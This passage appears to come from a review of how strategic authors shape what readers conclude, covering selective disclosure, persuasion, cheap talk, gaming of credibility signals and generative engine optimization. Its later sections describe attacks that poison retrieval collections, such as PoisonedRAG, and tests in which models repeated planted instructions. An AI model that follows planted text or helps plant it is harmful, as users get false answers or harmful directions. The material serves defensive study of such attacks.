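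Sellers with poor algorithms and plenty of data benefit at the expense of sellers with good algorithms and little data. The reader also needs some idea of how much data a seller was likely to have. If the reader knows the exact amount, concealment unravels as before, but without any idea of it, the size of the file is hard to interpret. The size would also stop being evidence if authors could invent records.

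Some authors have less freedom about what to leave out. Jiang, in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers hedge funds, which trade privately for a while before they seek outside investors. Investors don't know when the trading began, so a manager can leave out the early weeks, but can't remove a bad week from the middle. Suppose the weekly returns were low, high, low, high, high. The last two weeks contain two more high returns than low ones, and so do the last four. Jiang shows that the manager will disclose at least the last four, including a low return. A fund with only two weeks of history could have shown two good weeks but not four weeks, so investors trust the longer record more. Some unfavourable evidence in a document is therefore only a weak sign that the author has disclosed everything.

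### When the best of ten beats one at random

Readers have limited time, and search systems pass on only a few passages. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only *k* pieces of data and showed that the salesman will present the *k* most favourable. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, prove that a buyer who knows the salesman is doing this can be better off than with *k* pieces chosen at random.

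Suppose each study measures the true effect of a treatment plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An author runs ten studies and reports only the highest result. A reader who treats it as a random study will overestimate the effect by 1.54 on average. But the highest of ten errors varies less than a single error does, with a variance of 0.34 instead of 1. A reader who knows that the author chose the highest of ten results can subtract 1.54, which leaves a typical error of 0.59, about as good as averaging three random studies. Averaging all ten would reduce the typical error to 0.32.

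The reader doesn't need to know the rule exactly. If the author reported the best of a hundred studies and the reader assumed the best of ten, the corrected figure would be about 1 too high. But a reader who thought the two equally likely could subtract 2.02, the average of the two corrections. The remaining variance would be about 0.5, half that of a random study.

Whether selection helps the reader depends on how the errors are distributed. Exponentially distributed errors are never negative, and small ones are the most common, so a random study usually lands just above the truth. The highest of ten results is 2.93 too high on average, and its variance is 1.55 instead of 1. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that reporting the highest result from a larger number of studies helps the reader if −log *F* is log-concave (its own logarithm curves downward) and harms the reader if it is log-convex,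 where *F*(*x*) is the probability of an error below *x*. The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as floods, is the boundary between the two cases. For Gumbel errors, taking the highest of ten results adds 2.30 to the result and changes nothing else. Roughly, selection helps when very large errors are rarer than under a Gumbel distribution, because the highest results are then closer together.

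Reporting the best result and reporting the worst can't both leave the reader worse off than reporting a random one. With two studies, reporting one at random is the same as tossing a coin to decide whether to report the higher or the lower result, without telling the reader which it is. Telling the reader can't make them worse off, so at least one of the two labelled results must be at least as useful as a random one. When errors are normal, both are more useful.

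Di Tillio and colleagues find that, with normal errors, the reader is worse off if the results shown are those above a fixed cutoff, as in a journal that printed only large effects. The best of ten results rises and falls with the true effect, but results selected by a fixed cutoff are all above it whatever the truth, so weak and strong treatments look more alike.

This kind of selection also doesn't help the reader when documents merely support or oppose a claim. Suppose an author has ten studies of the kind in the review article and shows one favourable study if any exist. The chance that at least one is favourable is almost 1 if the claim is true and 0.89 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.12, compared with 4 for a randomly chosen study that turns out to be favourable. The reader can benefit only if the evidence is measured on a scale where a better case can produce a visibly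 better best result.

Some institutions use selection deliberately. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a French examination for teachers in which candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. They also show that a reader can gain by agreeing to look at only one result. If studies are cheap and the errors are normal, the author will secretly run a great many to find an impressive one. The reader expects this and corrects for it, so the extra studies do little to raise the reader's belief, but they make the reported result very precise.

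### Choosing what to find out

An author can also influence readers by choosing which investigation to carry out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but can choose its design, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows the design, starts with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches 50%.

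With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always discovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant therefore has a 50% probability of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts all 60.

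The judge reasons correctly. The evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which moves the odds of guilt from 3:7 to 1:1. The judge's belief is also correct on average, since 60% of cases end at a 50% probability of guilt and the rest at 0, for an average of 30%. But the investigation doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts 30 who are innocent, while acquitting everyone would have freed 30 who are guilty, so 70% of verdicts are correct either way. An honest report from an interested author can therefore change what a careful reader does without improving the reader's decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the same reasoning to lobbyists who decide which studies to fund.

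### Hidden repeats

The prosecutor's plan assumes that the judge hears about every test. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, an author announces one experiment and reports its result, but may then run others in private and publish only those that help. The paper's main example is drug companies. It cites a finding that only 40.9% of the trials due to report results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year. It also cites legal filings showing that GSK had concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

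An author's ability to run extra experiments in secret does no harm if the reader knows how many are possible. An author who could run three can run three uninformative ones and publish them all, which proves that nothing is missing. This ability can do harm when the reader doesn't know the limit. Dai and colleagues show that it then matters whether the author would still gain from running more experiments after reporting the first result.

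Suppose a client buys no units of a product if the probability that it is good is below 1/3, two units if it is from 1/3 to 2/3, and three if it is above 2/3. The probability starts at 1/4, and the seller wants to sell as many units as possible. With no hidden experiments, the seller's best test has a 1/4 chance of proving that the product is bad and otherwise raises the probability to 1/3. The client buys two units in the second case, so the seller sells 1.5 on average.

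But a seller who has raised the client's probability that the product is good to 1/3 would like to run a second, conclusive test and publish it only if the product turns out to be good, which would raise the sale to three. Suppose the client thinks there is a 50% chance that the seller could have run this test. If no second result appears, either the product is good and the seller couldn't run the test, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or the product is bad, with probability 2/3. The probability that the product is good drops to 1/5, and the client buys nothing, although the first result would have led to a sale if the client had known that the seller couldn't test further.

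The prosecutor has no reason to run further tests after the first investigation. If it leaves a 50% probability of guilt, the judge already convicts, and if it clears the defendant, the defendant is certainly innocent. Dai and colleagues prove that, in settings like these, an author is guaranteed to do as well as with a binding promise only if no result of the best public experiment leaves a reason to keep looking. If some result does, the author can't do as well when the reader is uncertain enough about the author's capacity, but can still come close when the reader is nearly sure of it.

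Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a conclusion more favourable to the author, in a model where even the first experiment is private. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the reader adopts it only if the probability that it is good is at least 75%. If the author is bound to publish the result, the author's best test passes every good product and a third of the bad ones, so the reader adopts two times in three. Suppose instead that the author can repeat a test secretly, and has a 50% chance after each test of being able to run another. The author then switches to a stricter test, which passes a bad product only 20% of the time, repeats it as often as possible and shows one pass if there is one. A bad product still gets at least one pass a third of the time.

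Taken at face value, a pass on the stricter test would make the product 83% likely to be good. A reader who allows for the repeats puts the probability at 75% and still adopts the product. The author loses nothing, but only because the test is strict enough that a pass persuades the reader even after allowing for the repeats.

The two papers give different results for cases like the client's. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem lets readers conclude anything from evidence they didn't expect. The seller can therefore still sell 1.5 units on average if the client would treat an unexpected proof of quality as a sign of a bad product, because the seller then has no reason to look for such proof. That is an odd response to proof, and when Arieli and Stewart require readers to respect whatever the evidence rules out, their condition for an author who always wants the same thing becomes equivalent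 to that of Dai and colleagues.

### A selector who would rather not choose

Since readers discount selected material, the freedom to select can harm the person who has it. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows this for proposals, though the logic carries over to evidence. In its model, a proposer sees several workable policies and puts one forward. A policy of type *x* is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the responder, and both get 0 if the responder rejects it. Types follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so a policy picked at random is worth 1 to each on average.

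If the responder can't evaluate policies at all, the proposer always puts forward the one with the highest *x*. With three policies, the highest *x* averages 1.83, which leaves the responder an average of 0.17, so the responder accepts. With four, it averages 2.08, so the responder expects to lose and rejects everything, and the proposer gets nothing. The proposer therefore does best by choosing when there are up to three policies, but with four or more would do better with a policy drawn at random, because the responder would accept it and both would expect to gain 1.

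The result is weaker, but still holds, when the responder can sometimes check proposals. Ali and colleagues work out the case of eight policies and a responder who can evaluate the proposal a quarter of the time. The proposer puts forward a policy that benefits both sides in about 84% of cases, since an informed responder would reject anything else. Yet a responder who can't evaluate the proposal accepts only 17% of the time, and overall about two-thirds of proposals fail. The proposer's expected payoff is 0.58 and the responder's is 0.10. Random selection would raise these to 0.90 and 1.03. A binding promise to offer only policies that benefit both would raise them to 1.47 and 0.53. Both alternatives require the responder to be able to verify that the proposer has given up the choice.

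## What happens to signs of credibility once authors know they are rewarded?

An author with a genuine certificate can hide it but can't alter it. Most claims in retrieved documents lack this protection against alteration, because anyone can write that a product is excellent or that experts recommend it, and few readers can check. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can verify it.

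### Talk that costs nothing

A reader can still learn from cheap talk if the author's interests partly match the reader's, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much. In the standard example, the author knows the quality θ of something, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The reader wants an estimate equal to θ, while the author wants the reader's estimate to be θ + *b*, where *b* is the author's bias. Each incurs a penalty equal to the squared distance between the estimate and the value they want.

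The reader can't rely on exact numbers here, because the author would add *b* if the reader took them at face value, 2*b* if the reader subtracted *b*, and so on. But the author can credibly use a few vague messages, such as "poor", "fair" and "good", because claiming the next category up would usually raise the reader's estimate by more than the author wants.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, finds the ranges by looking at authors on the boundary between two messages. Suppose the boundary is at quality *t*, the lower message covers a range of width ℓ, and the upper one covers a range of width ℓ′. The reader responds to each message with the middle of its range, which is *t* − ℓ/2 or *t* + ℓ′/2. An author with quality exactly *t* must find the two equally good, so the estimate this author wants has to lie halfway between them:

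*t* + *b* = *t* + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4

This gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4*b*, so each message covers a range 4*b* wider than the one below it. With a bias of 1/20, the ranges widen by 0.2 each time, and three of them fit between 0 and 1.

| Message | Quality it covers | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Fair" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Good" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

Four messages would need a total width of more than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, so this author can use at most three. With a bias of 1/4 or more, the second message alone would need a range wider than 1, so the reader learns nothing. Praise is the vaguest message because the author wants to exaggerate upwards.

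Even a small bias substantially hurts both the reader and the author. With three messages, the reader's typical error is 0.13, compared with 0.29 for a reader who hears nothing and zero for one who knows the truth. The author's average penalty is 0.018, but it would be 0.0025 if the author could make a binding promise to report θ exactly. Three messages are the best case. As with Milgrom's salesman, an arrangement in which the reader ignores everything is also stable.

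Many authors want the highest possible estimate whatever the truth is. If a seller gains equally from selling a good or a bad product, praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, but comparisons can still be informative. In an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Wolitzky presents, a seller has two products, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer has an alternative that is also worth somewhere from 0 to 1. Without information, the buyer expects either product to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller says which product is better, the buyer expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys two-thirds of the time. The seller has no reason to name the wrong one. Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust, because if one product earned the seller slightly more profit, the seller would recommend it whether or not it was better.

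Authors may also be franker than the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the author's role, with the payoffs spelled out, and collected almost 40,000 messages. They scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). With a bias of 0.12, the models averaged 0.82, while the most informative stable arrangement would score 0.18. The models mostly reported θ + *b*, so a reader who knows this can recover θ by subtracting *b*. But the reader in this test was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages afterwards, and an author gains nothing by being vague with such a reader. The test therefore doesn't show how models write when vagueness would benefit them.

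Random errors in messages can sometimes help a reader learn more, because they make the reader react less sharply. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies a channel that occasionally replaces the author's message with a random one. In its example, the author's bias is 1/10 and one message in 126 is replaced. An author with quality between 0 and 0.04 sends the lowest message, but the reader estimates 0.10 instead of 0.02 because the message may be an error. This higher estimate is closer to what the author wants, so the author is more willing to admit to low quality. The reader can then distinguish three levels of quality instead of two, and the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

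### Features that cost something to fake

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* observes that most theory assumes either that authors can't lie or that they can lie without effort or penalty. Many of the signs readers use to judge documents fall between these extremes. References, an official tone and structured data, such as tables and labelled fields that software can read, all take some work to produce. They are informative if careful authors produce them more often than careless authors do.

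Signs of credibility become less informative when authors learn that they are rewarded. Suppose 80% of accurate pages and 20% of inaccurate ones have a list of references, so a list has a likelihood ratio of 4. Page owners then discover that search systems favour such lists, and half of the pages without a list in each group add one. Now 90% of accurate pages and 60% of inaccurate ones have a list, and the ratio falls to 1.5. The lack of a list still counts against a page by 4 to 1, but only half as many pages lack one.

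In this example the authors' response is fixed. In practice it depends on how much weight readers give the feature, which is the problem that Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study. In their model, each page has a quality η, and its owner has a gaming ability γ, which reflects skill, money and willingness to game the system. Suppose that the two are unrelated and that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The reader sees only a feature *x* and estimates quality as β*x*, where β is the weight on the feature. Owners inflate the feature in proportion to that weight:

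*x* = η + βγ

The error in the reader's estimate is then β*x* − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η, and its average square is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term comes from giving real quality too little weight, and the second from gaming. The second term has such a high power of β because owners inflate the feature by βγ, and the reader then multiplies the inflated feature by β again.

| Weight in use | Weight that would best fit the resulting data | Average squared error |
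|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.313 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

A naive reader studies the pages before anyone has a reason to game them, finds that the feature matches quality perfectly, and gives it a weight of 1. Owners respond by inflating the feature, and the error rises to 1, the same as if the reader had ignored it. If the reader collects new data, the best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + β²), where β is the weight in use, which gives 0.5. At that weight owners inflate less, so the feature becomes more reliable and the best fit rises to 0.8. It next falls to 0.61, and the swings shrink until the weight settles at about 0.68. At that point the weight in use is also the best fit to the data, so neither side has a reason to change.

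The reader can reduce the error by 9% by committing to a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.68. At 0.68 the reader makes the best possible use of the data, and the whole error of 0.318 comes from the damage that gaming has done to the feature. At 0.59 there is less gaming, and the best possible use of the data would leave an error of only 0.258. Giving the feature less weight than the best fit adds 0.031, for a total of 0.289. When the reader lowers the weight slightly from 0.68, the departure from the best fit adds almost no error, while the reduction in gaming improves the data immediately.

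Keeping to a weight of 0.59 is difficult because the data now support 0.74. A reader who switched to 0.74 would reduce the error to 0.258 until owners adapted, after which it would rise to 0.370. For documents that already exist, the higher weight is correct under Bayes' rule. Underusing the feature helps only because the reader's policy affects what people write next.

Underusing a feature therefore helps only a reader with enough influence to change how authors behave. Frankel and Kartik apply their result to Google's search rankings and Amazon's use of customer reviews. A small system can't change how people write for the web, so it would lose accuracy and gain nothing by underusing a feature. When many such systems compete, each uses the data as well as it can, and the weight ends up at 0.68.

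When signs of credibility are easier to inflate, any weight placed on them leads to more error. Language models make it easy to produce official-sounding text with references. If a given weight led to three times as much inflation as before, the equilibrium weight would fall to 0.40 and the best weight to commit to would fall to 0.33. Even with that commitment, the error would be 0.56, about twice the earlier figure.

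### Fixed reliability scores

Some retrieval systems, such as the source-aware reranker, give each type of source a fixed score. Fixing the score is a form of commitment, but it helps only if the score is low enough. Designers who base scores on how well a feature predicted accuracy before anyone gamed it are using the naive weight of 1. If they keep re-estimating the scores as authors adapt, they can expect to reach 0.68. To reach 0.59, they would have to set scores lower than current error rates justify and keep them there even when an audit shows that the feature deserves more.

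Some features need a smaller reduction in weight than others. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on current borrowing, if the history is harder to manipulate. For documents, a site's record over ten years is probably harder to fake than its tone, though someone can buy an old site along with its reputation.

### Competing to be cited

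Generative engine optimization is the practice of editing pages so that AI systems will cite them in their answers. *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal et al., 2024) named the practice and tested edits such as adding statistics. It measured a source's visibility by how much of an answer cites it and how early those citations appear. The paper treated optimization as something an author does once. The newer theoretical question is what happens when authors and platforms keep responding to each other.

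Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated five rounds of a contest between a platform and AutoGEO, an automated tool that rewrites documents to win more citations. Each query came with five candidate documents. AutoGEO had access to the platform's current defence and rewrote some of the documents. The platform compared the two versions, inferred what the tool was doing and updated its defence. When the defence was a warning to the answering model about manipulated sources, rewrites of shopping pages became worse than the originals after the early rounds. Unsupported claims and invented details accumulated, and the answers became less useful than they were without any rewriting.

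Penalizing signs of manipulation, such as tidy headings and confident summaries, also pushes down any good pages that have them. Xu and colleagues show theoretically that the platform's best penalty becomes weaker as manipulation and quality become more closely correlated, and is zero above a certain correlation.

Their proposal is to reward checkable content as well. The platform compares a page with its earlier version and counts the facts, figures and named citations that the earlier version supports and the new one makes more prominent. If there are *n* of these, the page's score is

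suspicion − λ · min(*c*ₘₐₓ, *c* · *n*)

where *c* is the credit for each item, *c*ₘₐₓ is a cap and λ is the strength of the reward. Pages with lower scores come earlier in the text that the answering model reads. A page about earbuds would earn credit for bringing forward their eight-hour battery life, sweat resistance and weight, but none for adding "industry-leading".

They compared this method with three other defences on up to 1,000 queries from each of three collections. The results for shopping queries, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writing the answers, were as follows.

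| Defence | Share of the rewritten pages' visibility that it removed | Final visibility compared with no rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to the answering model | 2.7% | −2.0% |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% |
| Deleting typical optimization phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewarding checkable content | 14.4% | +2.2% |

Xu and colleagues add the two columns together. By that total, their method came first for every combination of collection and answering model, beating the next best by 12.1 points on average. But the total is a poor measure of a defence because it is positive only if the rewriting would have raised visibility without one. If *D* is the first column and rewriting would multiply visibility by *V* with no defence, the total equals (1 − *D*)(*V* − 1). For shopping queries, *V* works out at about 1.19 in the runs with the reward and 1.01 in those with the warning.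 The higher total therefore comes entirely from rewrites that were better at attracting citations.

That could still be good for readers if the rewrites attracted citations by being more useful. Ratings by a language model give some support for this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rewritten shopping pages averaged 0.760 with the reward and 0.724 with the warning, and for factual accuracy they scored 0.820 and 0.778. The answers scored nearly the same, at 0.520 and 0.506.

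These simulations stop after five rounds, although a longer run looked stable. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) reports that whether such contests settle down depends on how the platform divides citations. In its model, a page is a point in a space of meanings, and its publisher can move it but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance from the original. The platform's answer is an average of the *k* pages closest to the question, sometimes mixed with the platform's own knowledge. At each step, one publisher makes any change whose gain in citations outweighs the penalty.

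If all the credit goes to the page closest to the answer, publishers can keep making small changes to get ahead of one another until the drawbacks of the changes outweigh the benefit of the citations. One publisher then reverts to its original page, the others scale back their changes, and the cycle starts again. In simulations with five publishers, 500 runs per setting and up to 1,000 steps per run, competition under this rule almost never settled.

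Dekel and colleagues prove that the contest always settles under a different rule, in which a page's share of the credit falls linearly with its distance from the answer, as long as the answer draws on every page. This is no longer guaranteed if the platform uses only the closest few pages, as ordinary retrieval systems do. Under a third rule, which divides the credit by an exponential formula, the contest settled in every simulation that used all five pages, but it can keep changing forever if the rule favours the closest page strongly enough.

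If pages keep changing, a platform that estimates weights from past data may never reach a stable value like the 0.68 in Frankel and Kartik's example. A platform can still be useful without that stability. Giving all the credit to the closest page usually produced more relevant answers and citations than the other two rules, but it left publishers worse off. It also produced less relevant answers than the other rules when the platform relied entirely on publishers' pages. The model measures how close a page is to the question or the answer, not whether the page is true, so it can't show whether competition makes pages more accurate.

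### Optimization that helps the reader

Some edits made to win citations are legitimate. Many retrievers overlook evidence that comes late in a passage, so an accurate page that gives its answer near the end can rank below a worse one. An author who moves the answer to the top improves the page's chance of being retrieved and helps its readers.

Frankel and Kartik advise underusing a feature on the assumption that inflating it does the reader no good. They note that the advice could reverse if the reader values what authors do to raise the feature. An employer might weight a test project more heavily than accuracy alone would justify because the project is useful work. By the same reasoning, a search system might give extra weight to checkable facts to encourage authors to include more of them.

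The choice of which feature to reward is then crucial. Xu and colleagues found that the original page supported most of the facts and figures that rewrites had added. Most of the added appeals to authority and outside sources had no such support, so rewarding them would encourage authors to invent them. The platform's description of authors' techniques also changed. By the third round without the reward, it included posing as an authentic source. By the fifth round with the reward, it included separating the main findings from secondary ones and giving recent, attributed information.

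Widespread optimization might even make a feature more informative. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the harm comes from differences in gaming ability, because a reader can subtract any inflation that is the same for every page. If good rewriting tools became available to everyone and the variance of gaming ability fell from 1 to 1/4, the best commitment would have an error of 0.14 instead of 0.29. Such tools could have the opposite effect if scrupulous authors declined to use them.

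All of this depends on checks that authors can't control. Xu and colleagues' method compares a page only with its own earlier version, so a false statement in the earlier version can earn credit when the author makes it more prominent. A new page earns no credit because it has no earlier version. The researchers tried to remedy this by checking claims against other pages, but many invented claims escaped detection when they let the simulated author publish a second page supporting those claims.

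## How far can planted documents change an answer?

Pages written for generative engine optimization are meant to win citations and may be accurate. People who plant documents in a searchable collection usually want a system to give a particular answer, often a false one, and they can write several pages that agree.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

The best-known early experiment is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers picked questions, chose a false answer for each, and tried to make RAG systems give those answers by adding a few texts to the collection. In one of their examples, the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the false answer is "Tim Cook". They assumed the attacker can add texts but can't read the rest of the collection or query the language model. In the stricter version of the test, the attacker can't examine the retriever either.

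A planted text has to meet two conditions. The *retrieval condition* is that the retriever returns the text for the target question. The *generation condition* is that the language model gives the attacker's chosen answer when given only this text, because a text that produces the answer by itself is also more likely to do so alongside other texts. The two conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeated the question would match the query almost perfectly but contain no answer.

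Zou and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, on three standard question sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The collection for Natural Questions held 2,681,468 genuine texts, yet five planted texts per question produced the chosen false answer 97% of the time, even in the stricter version. None of the five earlier attacks they tried for comparison reached 70%.

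A large collection gives little protection against planted documents because the model reads only the few top-ranked passages. Adding a million texts on other subjects wouldn't push the planted ones down the ranking. Text from honest sources could displace them if it matched the question equally well, but most questions have little such text.

The 97% applies only to questions on which somebody has already planted texts, so it doesn't measure how often planting happens. Zou and colleagues argue that planting is feasible, citing a conservative estimate that a malicious editor could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

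False passages can do as much damage when nobody planted them. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, imitated the errors that build up in neglected collections, such as outdated facts and mistyped numbers, and tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 42.3% right with no documents and 98.6% with accurate ones. With documents that contained a plausible wrong answer, it got 27%, hardly better than guessing among four options. The accurate documents were rewritten test questions with the answers included, so the 98.6% mostly measures how readily the model follows what it reads, as does the 27%. Across the tests, documents with false claims overturned 25% to 72% of the answers that models had got right with accurate documents.

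### Attacks and systems since 2024

Zou and colleagues needed separate texts for every question. At five texts per question, their method would have needed 10,000 texts for 2,000 questions. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates above 90% with 100 planted texts covering 500 to 2,000 questions on varied subjects. But this attack assumes full access to the retriever and has the same goal for every question, such as making the system refuse to answer or send the user to a harmful website. It therefore greatly reduces the number of texts needed to disrupt a system, but not necessarily the number needed to spread 2,000 different false claims.

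Other work has found that earlier attacks do worse in realistic systems. Many experiments scored each document as a whole and gave the best ones straight to the model, whereas working systems usually split documents into pieces and rerank them. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested PoisonedRAG and two other attacks under these conditions. For each planted document, they divided the best piece's similarity to the query by the whole document's similarity. With the smallest pieces, the median ratio was between 0.30 and 0.34 for all three attacks. Rerankers reliably promoted a piece only when the ratio reached about 0.70, and none of the planted documents did.

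Nie and colleagues give two reasons. Splitting a document can separate the part that matches the question from the part that supplies the false answer. Rerankers also prefer passages that answer the question on their own, which a text written to score well on overall similarity may not do. This protection is limited. Zou and colleagues said their attack needed only hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) in total, and texts that short might survive splitting intact. When Nie and colleagues designed an attack with splitting and reranking in mind, the median rose to 0.81.

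Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested only whether planted documents are retrieved. They used 623 queries and two scientific collections of a few thousand documents each, planting five documents (about 0.1% of the collection) for one query at a time. With a modern retriever that compares vectors, at least one planted document reached the top ten for every query.

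A planted document can reach the top ten without changing the answer. In one set of tests that combined keyword search with an older way of comparing meanings, relevant genuine evidence appeared in the top ten for 66% of queries before the planting and 55% after it, so the model would often have seen both kinds of document. The planter also doesn't have to foresee the exact question. For longer queries, planted documents based on two randomly chosen words of the query reached the top ten 39.5% of the time, and those based on four words reached it 89.5% of the time.

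Models differ in how often they follow planted text once it has been retrieved. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), a small study, placed planted documents with harmful instructions in the prompt alongside five harmless documents. GPT-5.3 repeated the instructions in 7 of 15 cases, and Llama 4 did so in 14 of 15. Since the planted text has to be retrieved first, an attack on a complete system succeeds less often than the results for either stage alone suggest.

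### What agreement is worth when someone may have arranged it

Planting can greatly reduce the combined likelihood ratio of 1,024 that five agreeing sources, each right 80% of the time, had in the example from the start. The targeting rate is the probability that someone has planted documents on the question being asked. Suppose that 1% of false claims have been targeted, that targeting makes all five passages agree, and that nobody bothers to plant documents in support of true claims. The chance of seeing five passages that assert the claim is then

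- if the claim is true: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277
- if the claim is false: 0.99 × 0.2⁵ + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0103

The likelihood ratio is about 32, which raises a claim with a prior probability of 1% to 24%. Naive updating would have raised it to 91%. When five passages agree on a false claim, planting is the cause 97% of the time, so honest error now hardly matters.

More agreement doesn't solve the problem. Write τ for the targeting rate among false claims, and let *A* be the event that all the passages shown, however many there are, assert the claim. A probability can't exceed 1, so

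Pr(*A* | true) ≤ 1

If the claim is false, *A* is certain when someone has targeted it and may also happen by honest error when nobody has:

Pr(*A* | false) = τ + (1 − τ) · Pr(*A* | false, not targeted) ≥ τ

Dividing the first by the second gives

Pr(*A* | true) / Pr(*A* | false) ≤ 1/τ

This limit doesn't depend on the number of passages or the reliability of the sources. With a targeting rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100, and it reaches 100 only if honest sources assert every true claim and no false ones. At that ratio, a claim with a prior probability of 1% would rise to about 50%. Raising it to 95% would require a ratio of 1,881, which agreeing passages can provide only if fewer than 1 false claim in 1,881 has been targeted.

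With ordinary sources, the ratio doesn't even keep rising towards the limit.

| Passages that agree | Ratio with no planting | Ratio if 1% of false claims are targeted | Belief with planting, from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 4% |
| 3 | 64 | 29 | 22% |
| 4 | 256 | 35 | 26% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 24% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 11 | 10% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 1.2 | 1% |

Unanimous agreement is the strongest evidence for a claim at four passages, because honest sources make mistakes. Twenty sources that are each right 80% of the time would all assert a true claim only about 1% of the time, while planted documents agree every time. From 21 passages onwards, unanimity is slight evidence against the claim.

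Gunn and colleagues described this effect in *Too Good to Be True* (2016), with examples from archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. They showed that even a small chance of a systemic failure, one that affects all the evidence at once, can make confidence fall as unanimous support accumulates. Such a failure may produce agreement whether or not the hypothesis is true. The equivalent for documents would be supporters of true claims planting pages as often as supporters of false ones. The ratio for twenty passages would then be 2.1, and with more passages it would approach 1 without going below it.

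A dissenting passage can therefore strengthen the evidence for a claim. If planting always fills all five places, a result with four passages for the claim and one against can't have come from planting. Its ratio is about 65, twice that of five passages in agreement. But if readers came to trust split results, people could plant four documents and leave the fifth place for a dissenting passage. If everyone who targeted a false claim did this, the ratio for a four-to-one split would drop to 25.

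Even rare planting can matter. Five honest sources all assert a false claim only once in 3,125 cases, so a targeting rate of 1 in 3,125 halves the ratio to about 512. Planting has less effect when attempts often fail. If it fills the top five only one time in five and otherwise has no effect, a 1% targeting rate has the same effect as a 0.2% rate with no failures, and the ratio for five agreeing passages is about 141.

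The relevant rate is how often documents are planted for claims of the same kind, since people are more likely to target a claim that sells a product or helps a government at war than one about the melting point of an obscure compound. Laboratory experiments can't measure this rate because the researchers plant the documents themselves. Studies of working search services come closer because they show how easy planting is and what it achieves.

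### Ten AI search platforms

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google AI and the Chinese services Doubao and Wenxin. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites, but a few sites received a large share. The top 20 sites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of Wenxin's. Platforms also favoured sites connected with their owners. Sites connected with ByteDance, which runs Doubao, received 25.9% of the citations in Doubao's answers, 13.5 times their share elsewhere.

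Many of the favoured sites accept posts from ordinary users, including between six and ten of each platform's ten most-cited sites. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms behind frequently cited sites, and found low or moderate barriers to both on 15 of them. A reliability score for a whole site, like those in the source-aware reranker, would give a new user's first post the same weight as everything else there.

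The researchers then published articles about a made-up concept, a made-up product, and a matter of opinion that people had already discussed widely. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures so that the researchers could tell when an answer had used its content. They queried the platforms every day for a week.

| Topic | Platforms that cited the articles | Answers that cited them | Answers that used their content |
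|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Matter of opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

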